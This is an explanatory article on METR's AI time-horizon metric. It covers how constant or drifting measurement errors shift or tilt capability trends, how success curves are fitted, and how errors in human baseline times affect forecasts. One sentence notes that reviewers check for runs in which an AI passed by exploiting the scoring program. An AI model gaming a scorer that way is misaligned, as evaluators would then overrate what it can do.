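# Level and Slope in AI Capability Trends: Estimating the Real Growth Rate from Noisy Evaluations

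## What a constant factor changes in a forecast, and what it leaves alone

A capability trend is a series of measurements of what AI systems can do, plotted against the systems' release dates. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate when AI will reach abilities that matter for the economy or safety. A trend has a *level*, how high the capability is at a given date, and a *slope*, how fast it rises. A test can give a wrong estimate of either. If the test's tasks are easier than real work by a fixed factor, every AI, old or new, looks more capable than it is. If that gap grows over time, progress looks faster than it is. These two errors lead to very different forecasts, and a single year's results cannot distinguish them.

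The best-studied example is the *time horizon*, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR takes the length of most tasks from *baselines*, which are timed attempts by skilled people, and estimates the rest. One task, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each AI and put the horizon of o1, an OpenAI system of December 2024, at about 39 minutes. o1 would therefore be expected to complete a typical 56-minute task slightly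 less than half the time.

The 39 minutes refer to how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

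### The straight line and the constant discount

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the AIs between them fall close to a straight line:

log₂ h(t) = a + t/D

Here h(t) is the horizon of the leading AI at month t, a is the logarithm of the horizon at month zero, and D is the *doubling time*, the number of months the horizon takes to double. The slope is 1/D doublings per month. Kwa and colleagues estimated D at 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

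Now suppose that the horizon on real work is the measured horizon divided by some factor k, the same at every date. Call k a *constant discount*. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so the real line is

log₂ (h(t)/k) = (a − log₂ k) + t/D

The term with t in it has not changed. The line drops by log₂ k doublings and runs parallel to the old one. The measured line reaches a threshold H at month D × (log₂ H − a), and the discounted line reaches it at month D × (log₂ H − a + log₂ k). Subtracting one from the other leaves

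delay = D × log₂ k

Because H and a cancel out, a tenfold discount delays day-long and month-long tasks by the same amount, whether today's horizon is one hour or twenty. The delay does depend on the doubling time, which METR estimates at about 7 months for the whole period since 2019. Estimates for the years since 2024 are shorter, at about 4 months or, in METR's January 2026 figure, 89 days.

| Constant discount k | Doublings lost | Delay at D = 7 months | Delay at D = 4 months | Delay at D = 89 days |
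|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 47 months | 27 months | 19 months |

In METR's data, requiring higher reliability shortens time horizons by a nearly constant factor. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days instead of 207. On the seven-month trend, someone who needs the higher reliability therefore has to wait about 16 months longer, whatever the task.

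A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, provides a check on the formula. It compares two versions of the 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task drawn at random, where unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two versions are 21.1 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. With the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, that factor should delay a forecast by about 20 months. Both forecasts move by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030 for month-long tasks and from December 2032 to August 2034 for tasks of 125 years. Commenters linked to METR dispute that the gap between the two versions is so large, but the formula works for a gap of any size as long as the trend is a straight line. On one accelerating trend in the same reanalysis, the same factor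 delays the forecasts by only 10 or 11 months, because the extra doublings come later, when each takes less time.

### An error in the doubling time

An error in D works on the whole remaining wait. If the measured line has N doublings to go before it reaches the threshold, the wait is

D × (N + log₂ k)

so a discount adds a term inside the bracket while an error in D multiplies everything. Kwa and colleagues work through an example. From o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is about eight doublings, which at 218 days each take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon adds one more doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years.

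*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in early 2026 by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. The longest time horizon in January was about five hours, and the 2019 to 2025 slope implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the next leading AI, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weak evidence about the slope. One high estimate could just as well come from METR overestimating that AI's level as from a faster trend.

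Which of the two errors matters more also changes as AI approaches the threshold. With eight doublings to go, a tenfold discount distorts the forecast as much as an error of about 40% in D. Once AI can handle 12-hour tasks, fewer than four doublings remain before it reaches a working month, and the same discount nearly doubles the wait. Slope matters most in long forecasts, but an estimate of what AI can do this year depends almost entirely on the level.

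### The factor-of-ten claim

Kwa and colleagues at METR wrote beside their main chart that, even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead in under a decade to AI agents that could independently do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated that a tenfold error would shift the forecast by around two years, which matches the 23 months in the table. It also gave a cautious range of 1 to 4 doublings a year for the slope. At those rates, eight doublings would take two to eight years, a six-year spread that is three times the shift from a tenfold error in level.

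The slope is also more reliable statistically. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick easy ones, the measured horizons of all the AIs would rise together, and the trend line would move up without tilting much. This is why Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any particular AI.

Thomas Kwa repeated the point in January 2026, in a note for METR about the limits of the method. He thought the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which a straight extrapolation reaches one month, not the exact horizon of any one AI. He acknowledged how inexact those horizons are. Claude Opus 4.5 was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a forecast, that elevenfold spread amounts to only 3.5 doublings, or about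 two years on the seven-month trend.

All of this assumes that the factor is constant. METR's tasks may well be ten times easier than real work. In that case, the forecast holds only if the factor was also ten in 2022 and will still be ten in 2028.

### The drifting discount

Let the discount grow instead, doubling every Dₖ months from a starting value k₀. Then log₂ k = log₂ k₀ + t/Dₖ, and the real line is

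log₂ (h(t)/k) = (a − log₂ k₀) + t × (1/D − 1/Dₖ)

The term with t has changed this time, and the real doubling time follows from

1/D(real) = 1/D(measured) − 1/Dₖ

A discount that changes over time is a *drifting discount*. If measured capability doubles every 4 months and the discount doubles every 12, real capability doubles every 6 months, because 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. Eight doublings then take four years instead of two years and eight months, even if the discount today is exactly 1. The same drift affects a slower trend more, turning a measured doubling time of 7 months into nearly 17. If the discount shrinks over time, real progress is faster than measured progress.

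Drift in the discount is hard to see while it is happening. If the discount doubles every year, a year of drift is about as large as the usual error bar on a single AI's horizon, which Kwa gives as a factor of about 2 in each direction.

The factor between two scales can change over time, however. Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons for six AIs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects for which annotators estimated how long a human would take. For GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, the horizon on METR's tasks was 7.2 times the horizon on SWE-bench. For o1, thirteen months later, it was 0.8 times. The likely cause is that the annotators' estimates were far too short for the easiest problems, which lowered the measured horizons of the weaker AIs. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench and every 143 days on METR's tasks. At those rates, the ratio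 between the two horizons should halve every 137 days, which is close to the roughly 125 days implied by the fall from 7.2 to 0.8. A comparison using o1 alone would have shown the two scales in good agreement and missed that the SWE-bench trend was about twice as fast.

Whether METR's tasks drift away from real work in the same way is disputed. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, grants that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. He estimates that horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's scale, are 33 times as long as the tasks AI agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those they manage at Google, and he argues that the gap is widening. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but no fixed delay would account for a widening gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*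 (2026) reports that success on internal research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, so AI is getting better at real work too. The disagreement is about how fast it is improving there relative to METR's tasks, which a gap measured at one date cannot show.

### Which errors move the line, and which tilt it

An error can therefore shift the trend line, tilt it or do both, depending on how the error varies with release date. Some errors clearly affect all AIs equally. Kwa notes that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less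 than 10% in every variation of the analysis. There wasn't enough data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

Newer AIs' horizons are estimated from longer tasks, so an error that depends on task length also depends on the date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The measured horizons of the leading AIs therefore grow faster than their ability while those horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes.

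Kwa doubts that errors of this sort could change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. A simple calculation mostly supports him. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between, a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be a little over 9. An error confined to the longest tasks is a bigger problem, because it distorts both the newest AIs' measured horizons and the recent trend. Most of those tasks have no baselines, and Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 for that reason. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. From o1 to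 Claude Opus 4.5, about a year later, the measured horizon doubled roughly every 4 months. If the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 were too high by a factor of 2, the real doubling time would be about 6 months.

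## Estimating one AI's horizon from passes and failures

METR estimates each AI's horizon from a curve of its success rate against task length. The curve has two parameters, the horizon and the steepness, and the data determine the steepness much less precisely. An error in steepness can raise a strong AI's estimated horizon and lower a weak one's, so the method used to fit each AI's curve can change the slope of the trend across AIs.

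### The tasks and the runs

METR (2026) released its current task suite, TH1.1, in January. METR started with the 170 tasks in its March 2025 suite, TH1.0, then added 73 and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 tasks, generally because their instructions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on or their scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

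The tasks come from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST has 157 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from about a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. RE-Bench contributes the remaining five, which are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but nearly all the published statistical work uses TH1.0 or TH1.1.

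Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on each task, and METR now launches six runs. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench means the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI passed by exploiting the scoring program.

Eight runs on one task give much less information than single runs on eight different tasks, because an AI tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. If runs were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs would show all passes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% do. Similar tasks are also partly redundant, and METR sorts its 228 tasks into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

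### The success curve

METR assumes that an AI's probability of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the probability is one half for any β. The curve is logistic in ln t because the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly as ln t rises.

For each AI separately, METR chooses the h and β that maximise

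Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over tasks, S is the AI's observed success rate on a task, and p is the rate the curve predicts. A task's weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has the total weight of 4 unrelated tasks. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%. METR computes the error bars by repeating the fit on resampled families, tasks and runs.

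Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

Suppose an AI passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on 4-hour tasks. The log-odds of passing fall by 2.77, from +1.39 to −1.39. The longer tasks are 16 times as long, and ln 16 is also 2.77, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 15 minutes, which matches the pass rate we started with. If β were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were still one hour, the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes.

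The curve passes exactly through both points when there are only two task lengths, but it must miss most of the points when there are 228 tasks. The fit then depends on which misses lower the sum above the most.

### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code multiplied the sum by a constant C, set to 10, subtracted β², and maximised the result. Statisticians often use penalties of this kind, known as regularization, to avoid fitting noise. This one favoured a small β and made every curve flatter than the data warranted. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained the mistake in a research note that METR published in March 2026. METR has since set C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

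Barry reports that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones. This can happen because a penalty can flatten the fitted curve by lowering β. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so the data fix its curve best at lengths where it usually succeeds. If it passes 80% of the time at 3 hours, its 50% horizon is 3 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 12 hours if β is 1 and 17 hours if a penalty lowers β to 0.8. A weak AI fails most of the suite, so the data fix its curve best at lengths where it usually fails. If it passes 20% of the time at 12 minutes, its 50% horizon is 12 / 4^(1/β) minutes, which is 3 minutes if β is 1 and 2.1 minutes if β is 0.8.

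The same flattening has raised the strong AI's horizon by 41% and lowered the weak one's by 29%, so the ratio between them has doubled from 240 to 480. If the two AIs came out three years apart, the doubling time between them has dropped from 4.6 months to 4.0, though neither AI's abilities have changed.

The real error was smaller. Correcting it cut recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In METR's January figures, which still contained the mistake, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings in 32 months. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% lengthens the doubling time between those two AIs from 5.0 months to 5.2. Any upward correction to GPT-4's horizon would lengthen it a little more. The mistake therefore made the trend look slightly too steep, but it would barely have changed a forecast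 based on the long-run slope.

The penalty lowered the 80% horizon for every AI, with the largest drops for the early ones. For a weak AI, the flattening lowers the 50% horizon and widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and both effects lower the 80% horizon.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

Removing the penalty eliminated only some of the spurious flatness. AIs sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 (ln 1000) where the curve predicts 99.9% success, but by only 0.69 where it predicts 50%. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts as much as ten at the horizon, and the fit reduces this loss by lowering β, which flattens the curve.

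For an AI in the middle of the range, results on longer tasks limit the error in the estimate. An AI near the top of the range has few such results, because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The curve flattens and its 50% point moves to a longer task length.

Barry showed the size of the effect by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6. He set every result on tasks under 15 minutes to success, which can only improve the AI's record. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the two horizons implies that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. No other AI's 50% horizon dropped substantially under the same change.

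Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 did much to create an impression of accelerating progress. The estimate was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. An estimate of 9 hours would have been one and a half times that figure, so about 40% of the jump, counted in doublings, comes from the way a logistic curve handles failures on easy tasks. Both 9 and 12 hours lie well inside METR's wide interval.

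A few tasks at the other end of the range matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and on the private tasks alone Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 40% lower. For most other AIs, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how far a handful of tasks can move one AI's horizon.

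### Alternative curves and how well they predict

Barry fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Several of them make failures on easy tasks less surprising. One multiplies all predicted success rates by 0.995, a *reliability ceiling* under which even the easiest task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. A single failure can therefore lower the log-likelihood by at most ln 200, or 5.3, which is nearly eight times the reduction from a failure at 50%. The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails, so a standard Cauchy curve is only at about 95% where a standard logistic curve reaches 99.9%. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, with task failure in place of death. Two other fits minimise squared error instead of maximising likelihood, which limits how much any one unexpected result can affect the fit.

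Non-parametric methods don't assume a formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, LOESS, fits a short straight line around each length, giving the nearest tasks the most weight.

The alternative with the best results changes the least. It keeps the logistic curve but gives all AIs the same steepness, so that each AI has only its horizon to estimate. For four of the fits to Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons follow from the noise-corrected values and percentage changes that Barry reports:

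| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own steepness | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 9 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 10 |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5 |

Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted held-out results. For each AI and each task family, he refitted the curve without that AI's runs on the family, then scored its predictions for those runs. He left out whole families because the tasks within one can be so alike that results on some would make the rest easy to predict. Shared steepness scored best on both squared error and likelihood. The original logistic curve, the reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and LOESS followed with about equal scores.

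Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, but divided the families differently and used a wider set of scores. Shared steepness did better than separate steepness on 11 of 12 scores, although a shared curve that could bend did better still.

AIs may still differ in steepness, but 228 tasks are too few to measure the differences, and estimating them adds more noise than information. Barry came to this version while correcting the regularization mistake. Pulling steepness towards zero had no good justification, so he tried pulling it towards the average of all AIs instead. The harder he pulled, the better the predictions became, and pulling all the way gives every AI the same steepness.

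So there is a good case for preferring 8.4 hours to 12 for Opus 4.6. The difference is half a doubling, or about two months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The choice of curve matters less for most other AIs. According to Barry, reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, but he still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty.

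### The 80% horizon

On TH1.0, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, with almost the same doubling time. METR takes the similarity of the two trends as a reason to expect a similar trend at higher reliability too. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and taking logarithms of the formula shows how closely it ties them together:

ln h₈₀ = ln h₅₀ − (ln 4)/β

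If β is the same for every AI, the last term is a constant, so the 80% trend is the 50% trend shifted down. The two trends therefore have exactly the same doubling time, regardless of how the AIs actually perform.

METR's own fits let β differ between AIs, so the 50% and 80% trends could have disagreed, but their agreement was a very weak test. A ratio between 4 and 6 for the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon corresponds to a β between 1 and 0.77. If β had fallen steadily across that whole range, from 1 for GPT-2 to 0.77 for o3, the 80% horizon would have risen by 11.1 doublings between those two AIs, compared with 11.7 for the 50% horizon. Its doubling time would have been 218 days instead of 207, which is far inside the 50% trend's interval of 166 to 240 days, so the comparison would not have revealed a steady loss of reliability on that scale.

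The ratio has since moved outside the old range. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 56 and 15 minutes, a ratio just under 4. For Opus 4.6, a year later, the ratio is 10. If these estimates are right, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every three months between the two models, and the 80% horizon roughly every five. Counting Opus 4.6's easy tasks as successes lowers its ratio to about 4.5, and fitting all AIs with the same steepness gives each a ratio of about 5. Whether the 80% horizon is growing as fast as the 50% horizon therefore depends on how the fit treats a few failures on short tasks.

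In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, a check on the main result, and warns that it is not an independent estimate. Extra successes on the hardest tasks can flatten the fitted curve, which lowers an AI's 80% horizon even if it has become worse at nothing. A more flexible curve would help, but the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters.

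Horizons at higher success rates can't currently be measured. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no AI could score above 98%, and every AI's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Typical and marginal horizons

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss describes two 80% horizons: the *typical* horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the *marginal* horizon, for a task drawn at random. He thinks the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because users can't count on getting tasks of average difficulty.

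His statistical model comes from educational testing. Each task's difficulty depends on its length and a random deviation. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The invented AI from earlier, with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, succeeds 80% of the time on a 15-minute task of average difficulty. Suppose half of all 15-minute tasks are as hard as average 70-minute tasks, and the other half are as easy as average 3-minute ones. The AI then passes 46% of the hard half and 95% of the easy half, or about 70% overall. The hard tasks lower the overall rate more than the easy ones raise it, because a success rate cannot rise above 100%. With the same spread in difficulty, tasks would have to be about 8 minutes long for the AI to pass 80% overall. At one hour, the two effects cancel, so the two definitions agree on the 50%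 horizon.

Moss claimed that METR had computed the typical horizon and so overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. For the newest AI then in the data, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes. METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of each length, hard and easy, and never estimates what an average task of that length would be. Barry agreed and added that the shape of a curve fitted this way reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss conceded that "typical" was the wrong label for METR's method. He still doubted that it measured the marginal horizon, which he thought required explicitly averaging over the random deviations.

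The invented AI supports Barry's point. Its overall success rates, with the spread included, are 70% at 15 minutes and 50% at one hour. A logistic curve through those two points has a β of about 0.6 instead of 1, and its 80% horizon is between 6 and 7 minutes. The true marginal 80% horizon is just under 8 minutes, and the typical one is 15. So an ordinary logistic fit comes close to the marginal horizon without explicit averaging. The small difference arises because the averaged curve is no longer quite logistic.

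LOESS gives a more direct check because it smooths the observed success rates at each task length, so it measures marginal success without assuming anything about a typical task. For Opus 4.6 it gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as the logistic curve's 70. That would be hard to reconcile with a tenfold overstatement of the horizon.

Barry also suggested why Moss's marginal horizon is so short. Some task lengths are only estimates because no human success was timed, and errors in those estimates make tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are. Moss's statistical model treats that noise as real variation, which pushes the marginal horizon down. Barry's own Bayesian version, which handles tasks with estimated lengths separately, put the 80% horizons of recent AIs about twice as high as METR's. The three estimates thus differ by a factor of more than ten, with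 METR's between the other two.

Moss calls the gap between the typical and marginal horizons a level shift that makes little difference to timelines. But his statistical model nearly guarantees that result, because it uses a single number for the spread in difficulty among tasks of every length. The typical horizon therefore exceeds the marginal one by a similar factor for every AI. The factor is 26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 22 for the newest AI. If long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, the marginal 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, and the discount between them is changing.

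## Checking the human times that form the scale

The success curve places each AI on a scale of human working times, so an error in those times carries over to every horizon. Whether it also changes the slope depends on how the error varies with task length.

### How METR sets a task's length

Most HCAST task lengths come from contractors, who have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For TH1.0, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts.

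When nobody has succeeded at a task, or nobody has tried it, a METR researcher estimates its length from informal test runs and the times of similar tasks, sometimes with an expert's help. Such estimates cover 29% of TH1.1. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 have human times. Those five appear to be the RE-Bench tasks, whose eight hours are a time limit. People tried to score as high as they could in that time and could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

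The SWAA tasks take only a few seconds, and METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. METR's own staff therefore timed these tasks in a web app whose timer starts after the general instructions and stops at the answer. HCAST times include the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

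Some of these conventions affect all task lengths about equally. Kwa points out that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, and that people who already maintain a codebase are many times faster on it. If METR had hired people who took half as long on every task, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

The choice of average has a similar effect. A few very slow attempts raise the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. If the logarithms of individual baselines have a standard deviation of σ, the arithmetic mean of n baselines exceeds their geometric mean by a factor of about exp(σ²(n − 1)/2n). Barry puts σ at 0.78, so the difference is 22% for three baselines and 26% for four, in line with Kwa's figure of about 25%.

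Unlike these conventions, leaving out failed attempts has an effect that grows with task length. Suppose half the people who try a task would need 6 hours and the other half 12, and the slower half give up after 8. METR would record 6 hours, although the geometric mean of the times everyone would need is about 8.5 hours. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that they underestimated the length of these tasks. If so, AI is improving faster than their estimated trend.

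Kwa and colleagues left out the contractors' failures because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task, so many failures had little to do with difficulty. A success curve fitted to the contractors themselves gave a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

### How an error in the times reaches the slope

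Let t be a task's recorded length in minutes and τ its true length, and suppose that

τ = c × t^γ

When γ is 1, every recorded length is wrong by the same factor c. When γ is below 1, METR has overestimated long tasks relative to short ones, and when γ is above 1, it has underestimated them. An AI with a recorded horizon of h has a true horizon of c × h^γ, because it still passes the same tasks half the time, whatever length METR gives them. If the recorded trend after m months is

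log₂ h = a + m/D

then the true trend is

log₂ (c × h^γ) = log₂ c + γa + γ × m/D

The factor c appears only in the constant term, so it changes only the level. The exponent γ multiplies the slope, so the true doubling time is D/γ.

Neither number can be estimated from the AIs' results. METR's curve is logistic in ln t, and ln τ is ln t shifted and stretched. The curve therefore fits equally well on both scales, with a steepness of β/γ instead of β. Only better human times can show whether γ is 1.

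If the error changes by a factor of E between two lengths that differ by a factor of R, then γ differs from 1 by ln E / ln R. A threefold error changes the slope by 12% if it builds up over a 10,000-fold range, and by 48% if it builds up over a tenfold range.

SWE-bench Verified is a real example, since its annotators probably set the times for easy problems too low. To check the annotations, Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of the problems. Four came from the shortest category, to which Kwa and colleagues had assigned a length of 3.9 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on these, with a geometric mean of 33. The other two came from a category with an assigned length of 120 minutes, and the contractors averaged 132 minutes on them.

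Between the two categories, the assigned lengths rise 31-fold and the measured ones only fourfold, so γ is about 0.40. Dividing the SWE-bench doubling time of 70 days by γ gives about 173 days, which is much closer to the 143 days on METR's tasks. The correction also makes the ratio of an AI's horizon on SWE-bench to its horizon on METR's tasks roughly constant. Before the correction, the ratio was 0.14 for GPT-4 1106 and 1.3 for o1. Afterward, it is 2.4 for both and between 2 and 4.3 for the other four AIs. However, the correction rests on only six timed problems, which is very thin evidence.

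### The long trend and the year 2025

The same arithmetic supports Kwa's view that errors in the human times could not change the long-run doubling time much. Over the 10,000-fold range of METR's tasks, a threefold error would change a measured doubling time of 7 months to about 8 or 6.3 months, depending on the direction of the error.

Tom Cunningham's worry about long tasks without baselines concerned only the 2025 trend, which covers a much narrower range of horizons. With a threefold error over a tenfold range, a measured doubling time of 4 months could be as long as 7.6 months or as short as 2.7. Kwa estimates that horizons grew only about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper, and over that range the same error would change the slope by 61%. Kwa can therefore be right about the trend since 2019 even though Cunningham is right to doubt the trend of a single year.

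When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the recent trend did change more than the long one. METR added new tasks and revised the human time estimates of 26 existing ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing errors. METR also reused the old horizons for AIs from before 2023, which limited how much the long trend could change.

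### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimates

Barry measured how noisy the recorded lengths are. For baselines, he compared different people's successful times on the same task. For estimates, he used tasks that someone completed after METR had estimated their length. About 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, so with four baselines per task, 80% of the geometric means should fall within a factor of about 1.6. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

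Even when estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors make the longest tasks look too long. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that take 4 hours and 10 that take 16. One estimate in ten is four times too high, one in ten is four times too low, and the rest are correct. METR would then record 12 tasks at 16 hours, but 4 of them would really take 4 hours, so the geometric mean of the 12 true lengths would be about 10 hours. METR would also record one task at 64 hours that really takes 16.

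This pushes γ below 1 at the top of the scale, whereas leaving out failed attempts pushes it above 1. Barry's effect probably matters more for TH1.1, because leaving out failures can only bias a length that comes from baselines. But an expert could also consistently overestimate or underestimate the length of long tasks, and nobody has enough completed attempts at such tasks to find out.

Noise in the human times also flattens the success curve. Some tasks recorded as short are really long, so AIs fail more of the apparently short tasks than they would if the times were accurate. For the opposite reason, they pass more of the apparently long ones. As with the regularization mistake, a flatter curve raises a strong AI's 50% horizon and lowers 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues tested random noise on the AIs of 2019 to 2025 and found little effect on their forecast. Newer AIs are more sensitive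 to it because their horizons are closer to the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite.

### Estimating the effect of noise with SIMEX

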